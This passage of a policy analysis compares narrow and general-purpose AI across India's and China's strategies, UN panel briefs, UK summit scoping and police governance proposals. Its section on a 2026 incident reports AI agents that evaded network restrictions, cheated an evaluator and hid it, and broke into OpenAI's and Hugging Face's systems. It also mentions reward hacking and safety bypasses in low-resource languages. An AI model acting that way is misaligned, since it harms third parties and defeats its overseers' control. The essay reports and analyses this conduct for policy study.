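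Two differences remain. Unlike the Guidelines, the Survey would give some developers of general-purpose models extra duties over data. The Survey also puts small, specialised models in the first phase of its roadmap, while the Mission has already helped to pay for large ones. None of the documents specifies how to divide future funding between small and large models.

India may also be closer to the frontier than the Survey assumed. By August 2025 the Mission was offering 38,231 GPUs at subsidised rates. If all of them were Nvidia H100s in a single cluster, running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. But India's chips are spread across cloud providers and users. A developer also needs computing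 power for the many experiments before a final training run, and people who know which experiments to try.

### Can a late starter avoid dependence?

The main objection to the Survey's strategy is that a country that leaves general models to others will keep renting them. Jain and Thakur add that a bias in a foreign model passes into every product built on it, and that foreign models may represent Indian languages poorly. In 2026 the United States temporarily restricted access to advanced models, which prompted calls in India to speed up work on sovereign AI.

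The Survey says that complete self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor efficient" for India anyway. It recommends open models, which have been catching up with closed ones, and partnerships to secure chips. It also argues that India benefits from starting late because it can learn from the mistakes of the early leaders, which have committed to energy-hungry designs and large debts without certain revenue.

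The point about open models is the strongest of these. Indian engineers can adapt an open model without asking its developer, and nobody can withdraw it once they have downloaded it. But they still depend on a foreign company to publish the next one. The argument from hindsight is weaker, because it concerns wasted money more than dependence. If a foreign supplier overspends and then doubles its prices, its Indian customers pay for part of the mistake.

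The chapter's own section on skills gives the objection its best support. It explains that building models relies on "underground knowledge" that people rarely write down and learn only through practice. It recommends recruiting people who have worked on large models and having them train others. A country with no large models of its own would have to recruit all of these people from abroad and would struggle to keep them. The Survey's answer to the objection therefore works quite well for India's mix of narrow tools and a few general models, but would work much less well for a country that built only narrow systems.

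### The UN panel's brief on AI capacity

In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel published similar advice for all countries in its second thematic brief, just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The panel advises countries to choose based on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. Whichever route a country takes, the results depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. The panel calls data and its governance the most reusable investment and the one that currently gets the least money.

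Using existing systems and adapting open ones will usually mean using general-purpose models. The brief therefore supports leaving frontier AI development to others more clearly than it supports narrow AI. It presents narrow systems as one way to build local expertise, alongside adapting open models to local needs.

The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network, reports that applications designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. It does not quantify these benefits, so the finding supports funding such tools but does not indicate how much they would return. The brief also warns that AI performs much worse in many under-represented languages, and recommends that countries test systems with questions written by native speakers.

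The panel calls economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models "uncertain", which does not mean they are small. The comparison with narrow tools is also uneven. A screening device can be shown to work in one clinic, but the panel judges frontier models by their effect on whole economies, a test it does not apply to narrow systems.

### Which risks a country avoids

According to Xinhua's account, countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrow systems first, while preparing to share in the benefits. This is right for risks that come from building AI. A country that makes only crop-disease and X-ray tools cannot lose control of a frontier model in its own laboratory or have one stolen from it. It will not be left with a half-empty data centre if demand is lower than expected, and its officials can test each tool against the job it does.

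The claim fails for risks from other people's models. A criminal abroad can use a general model to attack a country's hospitals, regardless of what its science ministry funded. If someone used AI to make a dangerous pathogen, an outbreak would not stop at the borders of countries that build only narrow systems. Citizens and companies in these countries will also use foreign chatbots. According to the brief, users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so the countries least able to build general models may be the least protected when they import them.

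The panel's advice is conditional on effective guardrails being in place for frontier models before and during deployment. A country without frontier developers can set terms for products sold in its own market, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Open models are even harder to regulate because anyone can download one, and there may be no seller to hold to those terms.

A country that relies on foreign guardrails also has no guarantee that they will work. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

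Building only narrow systems could also add a risk, because engineers who have never trained or adapted a general model will find it harder to judge one. In July, the panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). The Survey partly addresses this with its plans for India's AI Safety Institute to test high-risk models jointly with its British or American counterparts. A country that builds only narrow systems has just as much need for an institute that can check how a foreign model behaves in Tamil or Assamese, and such an institute costs far less than a frontier model.

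## China: general AI in plans, principles and expert debate

In March 2026 China's parliament adopted a five-year plan that calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop in step. The preceding sentence of the plan calls for the country to explore development paths for 通用人工智能, which some translators render as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI". It is therefore unclear whether China is looking for a way to build machines about as capable as people or wants better versions of the AI its companies already sell.

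### One phrase, two meanings

In the phrase 通用人工智能, 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The phrase can therefore mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, unless the writer adds a definition or the letters "AGI".

A translator's note in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview published in English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for the translation "general-purpose AI". According to the note, Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition.

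Some Chinese texts clearly use "general AI" to mean AGI. *从基础智能到通用智能* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese engineering journal, gives the English "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" straight after the phrase. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, an undated draft on AI governance by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba, equates the phrase with "strong AI", the term the German government used for systems that equal or surpass people. But the same sentence describes large language models as a possible move from specialised to general-purpose AI, and treats that move as the leap to strong AI. The drafters apparently saw no sharp distinction between general-purpose AI and AGI, so English translators have to add one.

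Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than the ability to do a wide range of tasks, but it does not mention human level, so it matches neither English term. A single use of the phrase is therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government wants, and the measures officials attach to it are a better guide.

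### The phrase in national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, used the phrase in a box of research topics in its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", while *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) has "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson is right about "mathematical", but "general" could grammatically describe either the intelligence or the models. Either way, the item comes last in the first of eight research areas, after topics such as decision-making with incomplete information, so it was probably not meant to announce a national goal of building AGI.

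In April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 most senior officials of the Communist Party, gave the phrase much more prominence. The official summary of its meeting stated, in Heide's translation, that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and that risks also needed attention. SCMP's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the phrase as AGI, as did Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, in which Irene notes that this was apparently its first use in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. Beijing's city government had already begun funding an innovation park for general AI in 2021.

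Beijing's city government published two follow-up documents within weeks, and they are more informative than the Politburo's one sentence. They deal mainly with the shortage of chips and data facing teams that train large models. The city planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to give those teams priority. These plans fit general-purpose AI, which already exists. But the measures also call for new paths to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems, as Johnson points out. That wording implies something not yet built, so the city seems to have used the phrase in both senses in one document.

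In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI+" policy, which promotes AI across science, industry, public services and government. It aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its section on improving models supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model designs and more efficient training. Neither that section nor the adoption targets mention general AI. But because most AI agents for finance, law or software run on large language models, the policy still commits the government to general-purpose AI on a very large scale, without naming it or planning for AGI.

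The current plan is the National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). Its key sentence translates fairly literally as "Explore development paths for general AI". The Chinese has no word for "towards", so the path could be one that leads to general AI or one along which it develops. The next sentence supports the first, more ambitious reading because it uses a different term, 通用大模型, for the general-purpose large models that companies already sell. If the two terms meant the same thing, the plan would be calling for exploration of a product already on the market.

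In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), analysts disagreed about what the sentence means. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reads it as referring to AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, reads it as referring to general-purpose AI and considers it the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI. A line on brain science in the plan's box on frontier research comes at least as close. It calls for scientists to *build* "brain-inspired general intelligence systems", which is a more definite task than exploring a path.

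Neither line comes with a date, a budget or a test of success. Another contributor, Martin Chorzempa, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, so general AI takes up very little of the new material. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omits general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That claim is defensible only if one accepts Triolo's translation and discounts the 2017 research topic.

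### What the governance committee wrote

In June 2019, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published eight principles for governing AI, covering matters such as fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility. The office that carries out the 2017 plan had set up the committee to provide expert advice. The principles do not restrict development to narrow systems or name AGI.

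*新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) prints the Chinese text with a one-sentence official account of its drafting. According to that account, the committee collected suggestions online, had experts discuss the text repeatedly and consulted widely, which produced "broad consensus". Smuha's account of the European group, by contrast, describes an argument about AGI that lasted until the final hour. The Chinese account mentions no disagreements or rejected proposals, and gives no reason to think that any member proposed limiting the principles to narrow AI.

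The eighth principle comes closest to addressing general AI. The English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), calls for continuous research into the potential risks of a "higher level of AI". The English is unreliable elsewhere in the same principle. Its phrase "constantly upgrading the intelligence level of the technologies" suggests that good governance requires ever more intelligent AI, whereas the Chinese calls for regulators to keep improving the intelligent tools they use for governance.

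The Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several partners had published about three weeks earlier, name AGI and superintelligence and encourage continuous research on their risks. The national committee's vaguer wording, "higher level", covers a dangerous system whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI, but it also covers any improvement on the AI of 2019. Neither document assigns the research to an institution or explains what should happen if the risks turn out to be serious.

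In September 2021 the same committee issued six ethical norms. One, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Taken literally, this would prohibit any system, narrow or general, that people could not control. But the norms were soft law from one ministry's advisers, with no test for whether a system is under control and no penalty if it is not.

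The wording did spread, and Xi used almost the same phrase in October 2023 when he proposed principles for international AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call in July 2026 for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, was blunter at a forum in March 2026. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理：挑战与合作专题研讨会* (2026) reports Li's argument that people must define AI's future and resolutely prevent AI from acquiring abilities beyond their control. Li was calling for a prohibition, but no longer held office. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, picked its quotations to show that China might cooperate, so they do not indicate how much weight China gives these warnings relative to its wish to catch up with the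 United States.

"Control" is also easy to misread in translation. The five-year plan calls for AI chips and software to be 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", meaning that foreigners should not be able to cut off the supply. Sheehan found that the older official slogan "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" also referred, in context, mostly to national security and sovereignty. In contrast, the 2021 norm and Xi's 2026 speech refer to people controlling machines. A count of how often Chinese officials mention "controllable AI" would mix the two meanings.

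China's binding rules have concentrated on harmful content and influence over public opinion. Its first regulations on AI covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required safety assessments meant to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content. Beijing's 2023 documents also required security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could influence public opinion on a large scale. This test covers both a popular chatbot and a narrow program that ranks videos, but it could miss a model that is excellent at designing pathogens and has few users.

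The new plan calls for a system to manage AI risks over a product's whole life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also supports letting a new industry grow and having regulators step in when concrete risks emerge, an approach that law professor Angela Huyue Zhang calls "trigger-based regulation" in DigiChina's forum. This is reasonable for delivery robots, whose accidents are visible and limited, but it is a poor way to handle loss of control over AI, because the first clear trigger might be irreversible.

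### Five academics and their advice

Academics have more influence over AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives tend to dominate the debate, according to Sheehan. Well-connected Chinese experts can hold very different views, as five of the country's academics show.

Zhu Songchun wants the state to treat AGI as a national project. He returned from the University of California, Los Angeles to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, with support from the city and two ministries, and sits on China's top political advisory body. His conception of AGI differs from the large language models of American companies. In the interview that CSET translated, he argues that the emphasis on big data, computing power and chips is a narrative that favours the United States and weakens other countries' confidence. He wants China to explore several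 routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data.

Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes Zhu's own attempt, a virtual child called Tong Tong. She began in a small room, then moved to an apartment with a simulated family, and now solves problems in a simulated town. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent, and says that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds. He may be right about some of them, but his institute has a similar incentive, because it depends on public money for an alternative route. A character who manages household chores in a simulation also falls far short of the definitions of AGI that measure a system against human work. Zhu makes a stronger point about strategy, which is that a country short of advanced chips has good reason to fund research that needs fewer of them. Both the "AI+" policy and the five-year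 plan leave room for that.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. In February 2025, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025), he thought AGI was still far off. A year later, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview prompted by an open letter against superintelligence, he described AGI as an information-processing tool that has broad uses and approaches or reaches human level. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts people could not follow. He would rather slow its development than risk an irreversible mistake.

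This distinction would let a government build AGI while holding back superintelligence, but the boundary is hard to defend. Zeng ties it partly to consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure in a machine. An AGI as capable as the best AI researchers could also help build its own successor, and so might lead to the superintelligence he fears. Zeng has not always separated the two. In a March 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he warned that AGI or superintelligence might see people "as humans see ants".

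Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in a 2021 paper with co-authors that if an AGI could repeatedly improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Yet at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he called AGI a distant possibility. The two statements are compatible, because a danger can be both severe and distant, but a minister who heard only the second would probably not treat the risk as urgent.

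Andrew Yao wants faster action. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and trained many of the founders of China's AI companies at Tsinghua University. At the same Shanghai conference, he argued for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". His concern starts with the general-purpose models now in use and does not depend on whether anyone calls a later version AGI.

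Xue Lan, the policy scholar who chaired the governance committee, puts more emphasis on institutions. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) summarises the problems he described at a forum that March: technology moves faster than law; companies do not know what worries the government most, while officials do not know what risks the technology may bring, so the two sides can share a "common ignorance"; and guarding against the misuse of AI costs far more than misusing it. This diagnosis fits general-purpose models especially well, because their developers cannot list the uses in advance, but Xue did not limit it to them.

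Yao and Xue co-wrote the 2023 paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. "Managing AI Risks" warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction and asked large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and Xue's involvement shows that some members of China's official advisory bodies are seriously concerned about general AI. The paper did not call for a retreat to narrow systems, and none of the five Chinese academics has focused his advice on narrow AI.

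### Is AGI central to Chinese strategy?

Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, believes that AGI was once a distant research goal but is now an explicit goal of the Chinese state. In his account, the Party regards research on general models as inseparable from the wide use of AI applications, because the research brings independence from foreign technology and wide use brings growth and political legitimacy.

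Much of Johnson's evidence is local. Besides Zhu's institute and the Beijing measures, he cites a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, another in Anhui with over 300 teams and a three-year provincial plan behind it, and a Shanghai notice of April 2025 that divides the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Each used the disputed phrase. Replacing Johnson's "AGI" with "general-purpose AI" removes a good part of his case, but not all of it. The competitions were for *applications*, so they still make sense as contests to find uses for large models. Zhu's institute and the brain-inspired research do not fit that reading, because they aim at something that current models lack.

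Some of Johnson's national evidence is weaker. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", which are products that already exist. The 2017 plan's aim of "strong generalization capabilities" is not specific to AGI either, since generalisation means working on cases outside the training data, and AlphaFold, a narrow system, does that for new proteins. Johnson also reads Xi's 2018 call for breakthroughs as presupposing an ambition for AGI, although Xi did not use the term. If both using the term and avoiding it count as support, no official text could count against him. His article also quotes the term from the 2017 plan, then soon afterwards states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not invoke it by name.

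Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, gives a different account in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), contrasting an American path centred on improving models with a Chinese one led by applications. In Lu's account, China builds computing networks, opens up data, provides places for companies to try out AI, and lets general abilities accumulate as AI spreads through the economy. As evidence, Lu cites the 2017 plan's combination of technology, industry and governance, the application policies of 2022 to 2025, and a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing. Lu concedes that this approach takes substantial resources to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict.

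Lu also makes China and the United States look more different than they were. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but three months earlier China's parliament had adopted a plan containing 通用人工智能. The claim holds only if that phrase means general-purpose AI rather than AGI. Lu dates systematic American groundwork for AGI to the Obama administration's 2016 report, but that report did not propose to build general AI and advised that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

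Both can find support in two remarks Xi made at the Politburo's study session of April 2025, though neither mentions general AI. In the headline of CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, he urges the country to be "strongly oriented toward applications". In the Chinese summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, he also insists that China cannot gain the lead without breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

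Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create AGI. These statements do not settle whether AGI is a priority for the Chinese state. Charles Sun of Yale argues in DigiChina's forum that the state shapes subsidies and contracts, to which firms respond, rather than ordering firms to build particular models. A Chinese laboratory, like an American one, could therefore build AGI without its government having made it a priority.

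How China uses its scarce chips would be better evidence. The five-year plan asks officials to study the case for very large computing clusters and to help small firms rent computing power cheaply. It also backs a national network that, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, sends jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Such a network suits many separate jobs better than one huge training run, which needs tightly connected chips. Johnson's reading will look much better if the government builds the large clusters and gives a few laboratories most of the time on them to train successor models, while Lu's will look much better if most of that time goes to hospitals, factories and city offices running existing models.

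The numerical targets in the 2017 plan concern the size of the AI industry and those in the "AI+" policy concern adoption, so officials could meet all of them without any progress towards AGI. A dated target for model capabilities, with a budget and a responsible body, would also be strong evidence for Johnson's view, particularly if it came with an official definition of 通用人工智能. On the published record, Lu describes the main effort better, but goes too far in treating AGI as absent from the documents. China supports research that aims at AGI but has not made it the organising goal of its AI policy. That falls well short of the race that Jacob Helberg described when the US-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project in 2024.

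## The risk argument: what generality adds to danger

Chinese officials want AI to stay under human control, whether it is narrow or general. Anyone who wants to restrict general systems in particular needs a further argument, that generality itself adds danger. The usual version has four steps:

1. A general system can act in more ways than a narrow one.
2. It carries knowledge that is useful for harm along with knowledge that is useful for good.
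3. Nobody can test it on every use.
4. It may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, in settings they did not foresee.

If all four are true, a state has some reason to restrict general systems and allow narrow ones. But parts of the argument depend less on generality than on capability or autonomy. A narrow system can be highly capable or autonomous, and a rule aimed at generality would not cover it.

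### How much of the danger comes from generality

The claim about range of action follows from the definition of a general system. A fault in a program that reads X-rays can produce a wrong reading but little else. A fault in a language model with access to a hospital's email, patient records and purchasing could do damage in any of them. Access matters as much as range, though, because the same model in a chat window can only produce text, which does no harm unless someone acts on it.

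The claim about knowledge is mostly about capability. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include the point that the same properties of advanced AI create both its benefits and significant risks. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps with a vaccine and could help with a weapon. But a poor general model knows too little biology to be much help with either, while a specialised biology model may know more than any chatbot. Generality adds to the danger because a general model covers several dangerous subjects, so its developer has to guard against misuse in chemistry, biology and computer security together. A general model can also explain a subject to a beginner, which a protein model cannot do because it produces only proteins.

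Generality matters most in testing. If testers give an X-ray program 3,000 typical scans and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such scans is below about 0.1%. If they spread 3,000 tests evenly over 300 uses of a language model, each use gets ten, and ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% at the same confidence level. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a model that handles contracts well will probably handle leases well too, but users will also find uses that nobody tested.

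The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, reports that researchers and users often found abilities in leading models that tests before release had missed. Better prompts, new tools or a little extra training can also improve a model cheaply after its release, in which case the earlier tests measured a weaker system than the one people are using.

Narrow AI systems can also pursue unintended goals. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This endangered nobody because the program could only steer a boat in a game. A general system with a similar fault has more ways to pursue the wrong goal and meets more situations that its training did not cover. To be dangerous, it still needs enough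 autonomy to act on the goal and enough capability to succeed.

Generality is therefore the main issue for range of action and testing, but a secondary one for knowledge and goals. It adds danger more by making the other two properties more dangerous than by itself. Aguirre takes a similar view in Keep the Future Human, which uses "Tool AI" for systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers them probably manageable, at least in principle.

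### The policing paper and its preference rule

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) of the University of Leeds make the fullest recent case for the testing step. They argue that police forces are applying safety methods developed for narrow AI to general-purpose models, where those methods no longer work. They compare the two kinds of AI on four properties that official guidance usually covers.

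| Property | Narrow tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers define a correct answer before training and can calculate an error rate | A summary or an assessment has no single correct version |
| Bias | Auditors can compare error rates between groups | Bias may lie in the wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another |
| Explainability | Analysts can vary the inputs and see which ones change the result | The model writes a plausible explanation that may not match how it reached the answer |
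| Accountability | The tool gives a score and an officer makes the decision | The model does the analysis that the officer would otherwise have done |

Narrow tools have this advantage largely because of how people build them. To make a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers have to define the task, collect labelled cases and measure how often the program is wrong, which is much of the work of a safety assessment. Findings also carry over between similar tools, so a police force can learn something about one face-matching system from a study of another. Such tools are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for regulators to keep up with. A force that already has a language model can skip all this, because each new use requires only writing a prompt.

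Relins and Birks rely on earlier research, much of it from outside policing, rather than new data. In one study they cite, models that passed standard tests for bias still associated race with criminality when researchers tested them indirectly. In another, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both findings should worry an officer who has to judge a fluent report about a suspect. A direct comparison of a narrow tool and a general model on the same police task is still missing. The evidence supports the claim that general models are harder to check, but it does not show that they make more mistakes.

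They are also sceptical that human review can fill the gap. To find an error in a model's analysis, the reviewer has to know or work out the right analysis, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save. This is a real problem, but they overstate it, because checking is often faster than writing. If a summary of 200 pages of evidence gives a page number for every statement, an officer can check them without reading all 200 pages. But the officer would be much less likely to notice something the model had left out, and in a child protection case the omission may be what matters.

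Relins and Birks call their preference rule technological parsimony. If a narrow tool could solve the problem, and the data, methods and expertise to build one are available, the agency should choose the narrow tool. If no narrow tool is viable, the agency should record why, so that it adopts a general model out of necessity and not just convenience. A police force that wants to read number plates would buy a plate reader. A force that wants to summarise witness statements would probably find no narrow tool good enough, and would have to record why. Relins and Birks expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable.

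The preference rule concerns what public bodies should build or buy, and would not stop anyone from developing or selling a general model. The other main proposal is closer to a prohibition. Police forces should pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods and evidence for specific police tasks, and an independent regulator would decide when the evidence is sufficient. During the pause, the preference rule's exception for cases with no viable narrow tool would have no effect, so a force in that position would have to do the task without AI.

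Both proposals depend on how an agency classifies its tools. Relins and Birks count any system with a general-purpose model at any stage as general, however narrow the product looks. That is stricter than necessary for some uses. If a language model only copies registration numbers out of written reports, each number is right or wrong, and the force can measure the error rate as it would for a narrow tool. Their argument about updates is better. A supplier can change the underlying model, and approval of one version is poor evidence about the next. A force could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers and leaving it unchanged, though it would then have to maintain the model itself.

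### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Police tools mostly run only when an officer instructs them to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems without anyone directing their individual steps. The UN's scientific panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how OpenAI's agents behaved from May to July 2026, while the company was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

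*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to Scientific American, the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. The company was still checking whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

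The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on September 21. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that came together in a real system: the AI has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it has the capability to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to.

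The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Booth reports that observers called the incident with OpenAI's agents the first real-world case. The panel's definition gives that claim some support, because OpenAI failed to constrain the agents, although people eventually stopped them. The panel concludes that stopping them does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents now, particularly as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

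It draws two lessons. The more immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. A company can fix much of that with money and attention. The more serious one is that today's training methods can produce an agent that has its own goals, breaks safety rules it knows about and hides what it has done. Better network security would limit the damage from such an agent but would not change its goals. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that the panel had already warned in July that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions.

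The panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. Because its mandate is non-prescriptive, its brief makes no recommendations, including any to build only narrow systems. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments.

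Generality is not one of the three conditions, so a narrow program that could only break into computers might meet all of them if its developers rewarded the wrong thing and gave it a way out of the test. But the agents' wider behaviour suggests that generality played a part. A program built only for intrusion would probably not have tried to deceive an evaluator, because that takes some understanding of what the evaluator is looking for. The incident is strong evidence for limiting what capable agents can access, but weaker evidence for limiting how many kinds of task a model can do.

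People also disagree about how to describe what went wrong. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, mainly a very capable research model used only internally. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of language. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may help build the company's defence and neglect the decisions of the managers who set up the tests. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, so the choice of words could matter legally.

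The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI chose how to train the agents, what to connect them to and how closely to watch them, and the agents then did things nobody had asked for. An expert interviewed by Scientific American, who did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up, thought better planning could have limited the breach. He also thought the difference now was that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

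### Sorting systems by harm as well as generality

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes both frontier models and some specific narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities in the scope of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. A chart of the scope sorts AI by generality and by potential harm. The government included narrow systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. It therefore did not assume that generality is a good guide to danger, as a government would if it restricted general systems and exempted narrow ones.

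Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, used the same two axes in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and gave examples for each group:

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| More potential harm | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Highly capable models, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and more advanced ones |
| Less potential harm | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold | Less capable models, such as GPT-3 |

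Concordia AI's report covers the top row. A rule based on generality would cover the right-hand column instead, so it would include GPT-3 and miss the bioengineering models. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are both general, but they are in different rows because they differ in capability.

The chart has no scale for harm, so each placement is a matter of judgement. Some placements also go out of date. For example, few people would now group GPT-3.5 with the models of late 2026. Potential harm depends on use as well as design, so a program that recognises vehicles might belong in the bottom row when it manages a car park and in the top row when it guides a missile.

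Even the British government did not use both axes consistently. Its discussion paper for the summit includes the chart, but excludes AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3 on generality alone, because they cannot do a wide enough variety of tasks. The paper classes DALL·E 3 as narrow, while the European Commission's later guidelines treat the ability to make images from text as a sign of a general-purpose model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports calls at the time for the summit to look beyond frontier AI.

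### Narrow systems that can do great harm

The best-known warning about narrow AI in chemistry comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company. In 2022 its researchers reported that they had used a model built for finding medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of them, and making a chemical weapon takes materials and skills that the model does not provide. Still, the model was built for a single task, so almost any rule based on generality would put it in the lowest tier. Biological design tools raise the same concern, because a program that can design a useful protein may also be able to design a harmful one.

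Military targeting is a harder case for supporters of a generality test, because harm is part of its purpose. Concordia AI excludes lethal autonomous weapons from its report to focus on civilian risks, and the UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Many discussions of AI safety therefore omit narrow systems built for lethal military use.

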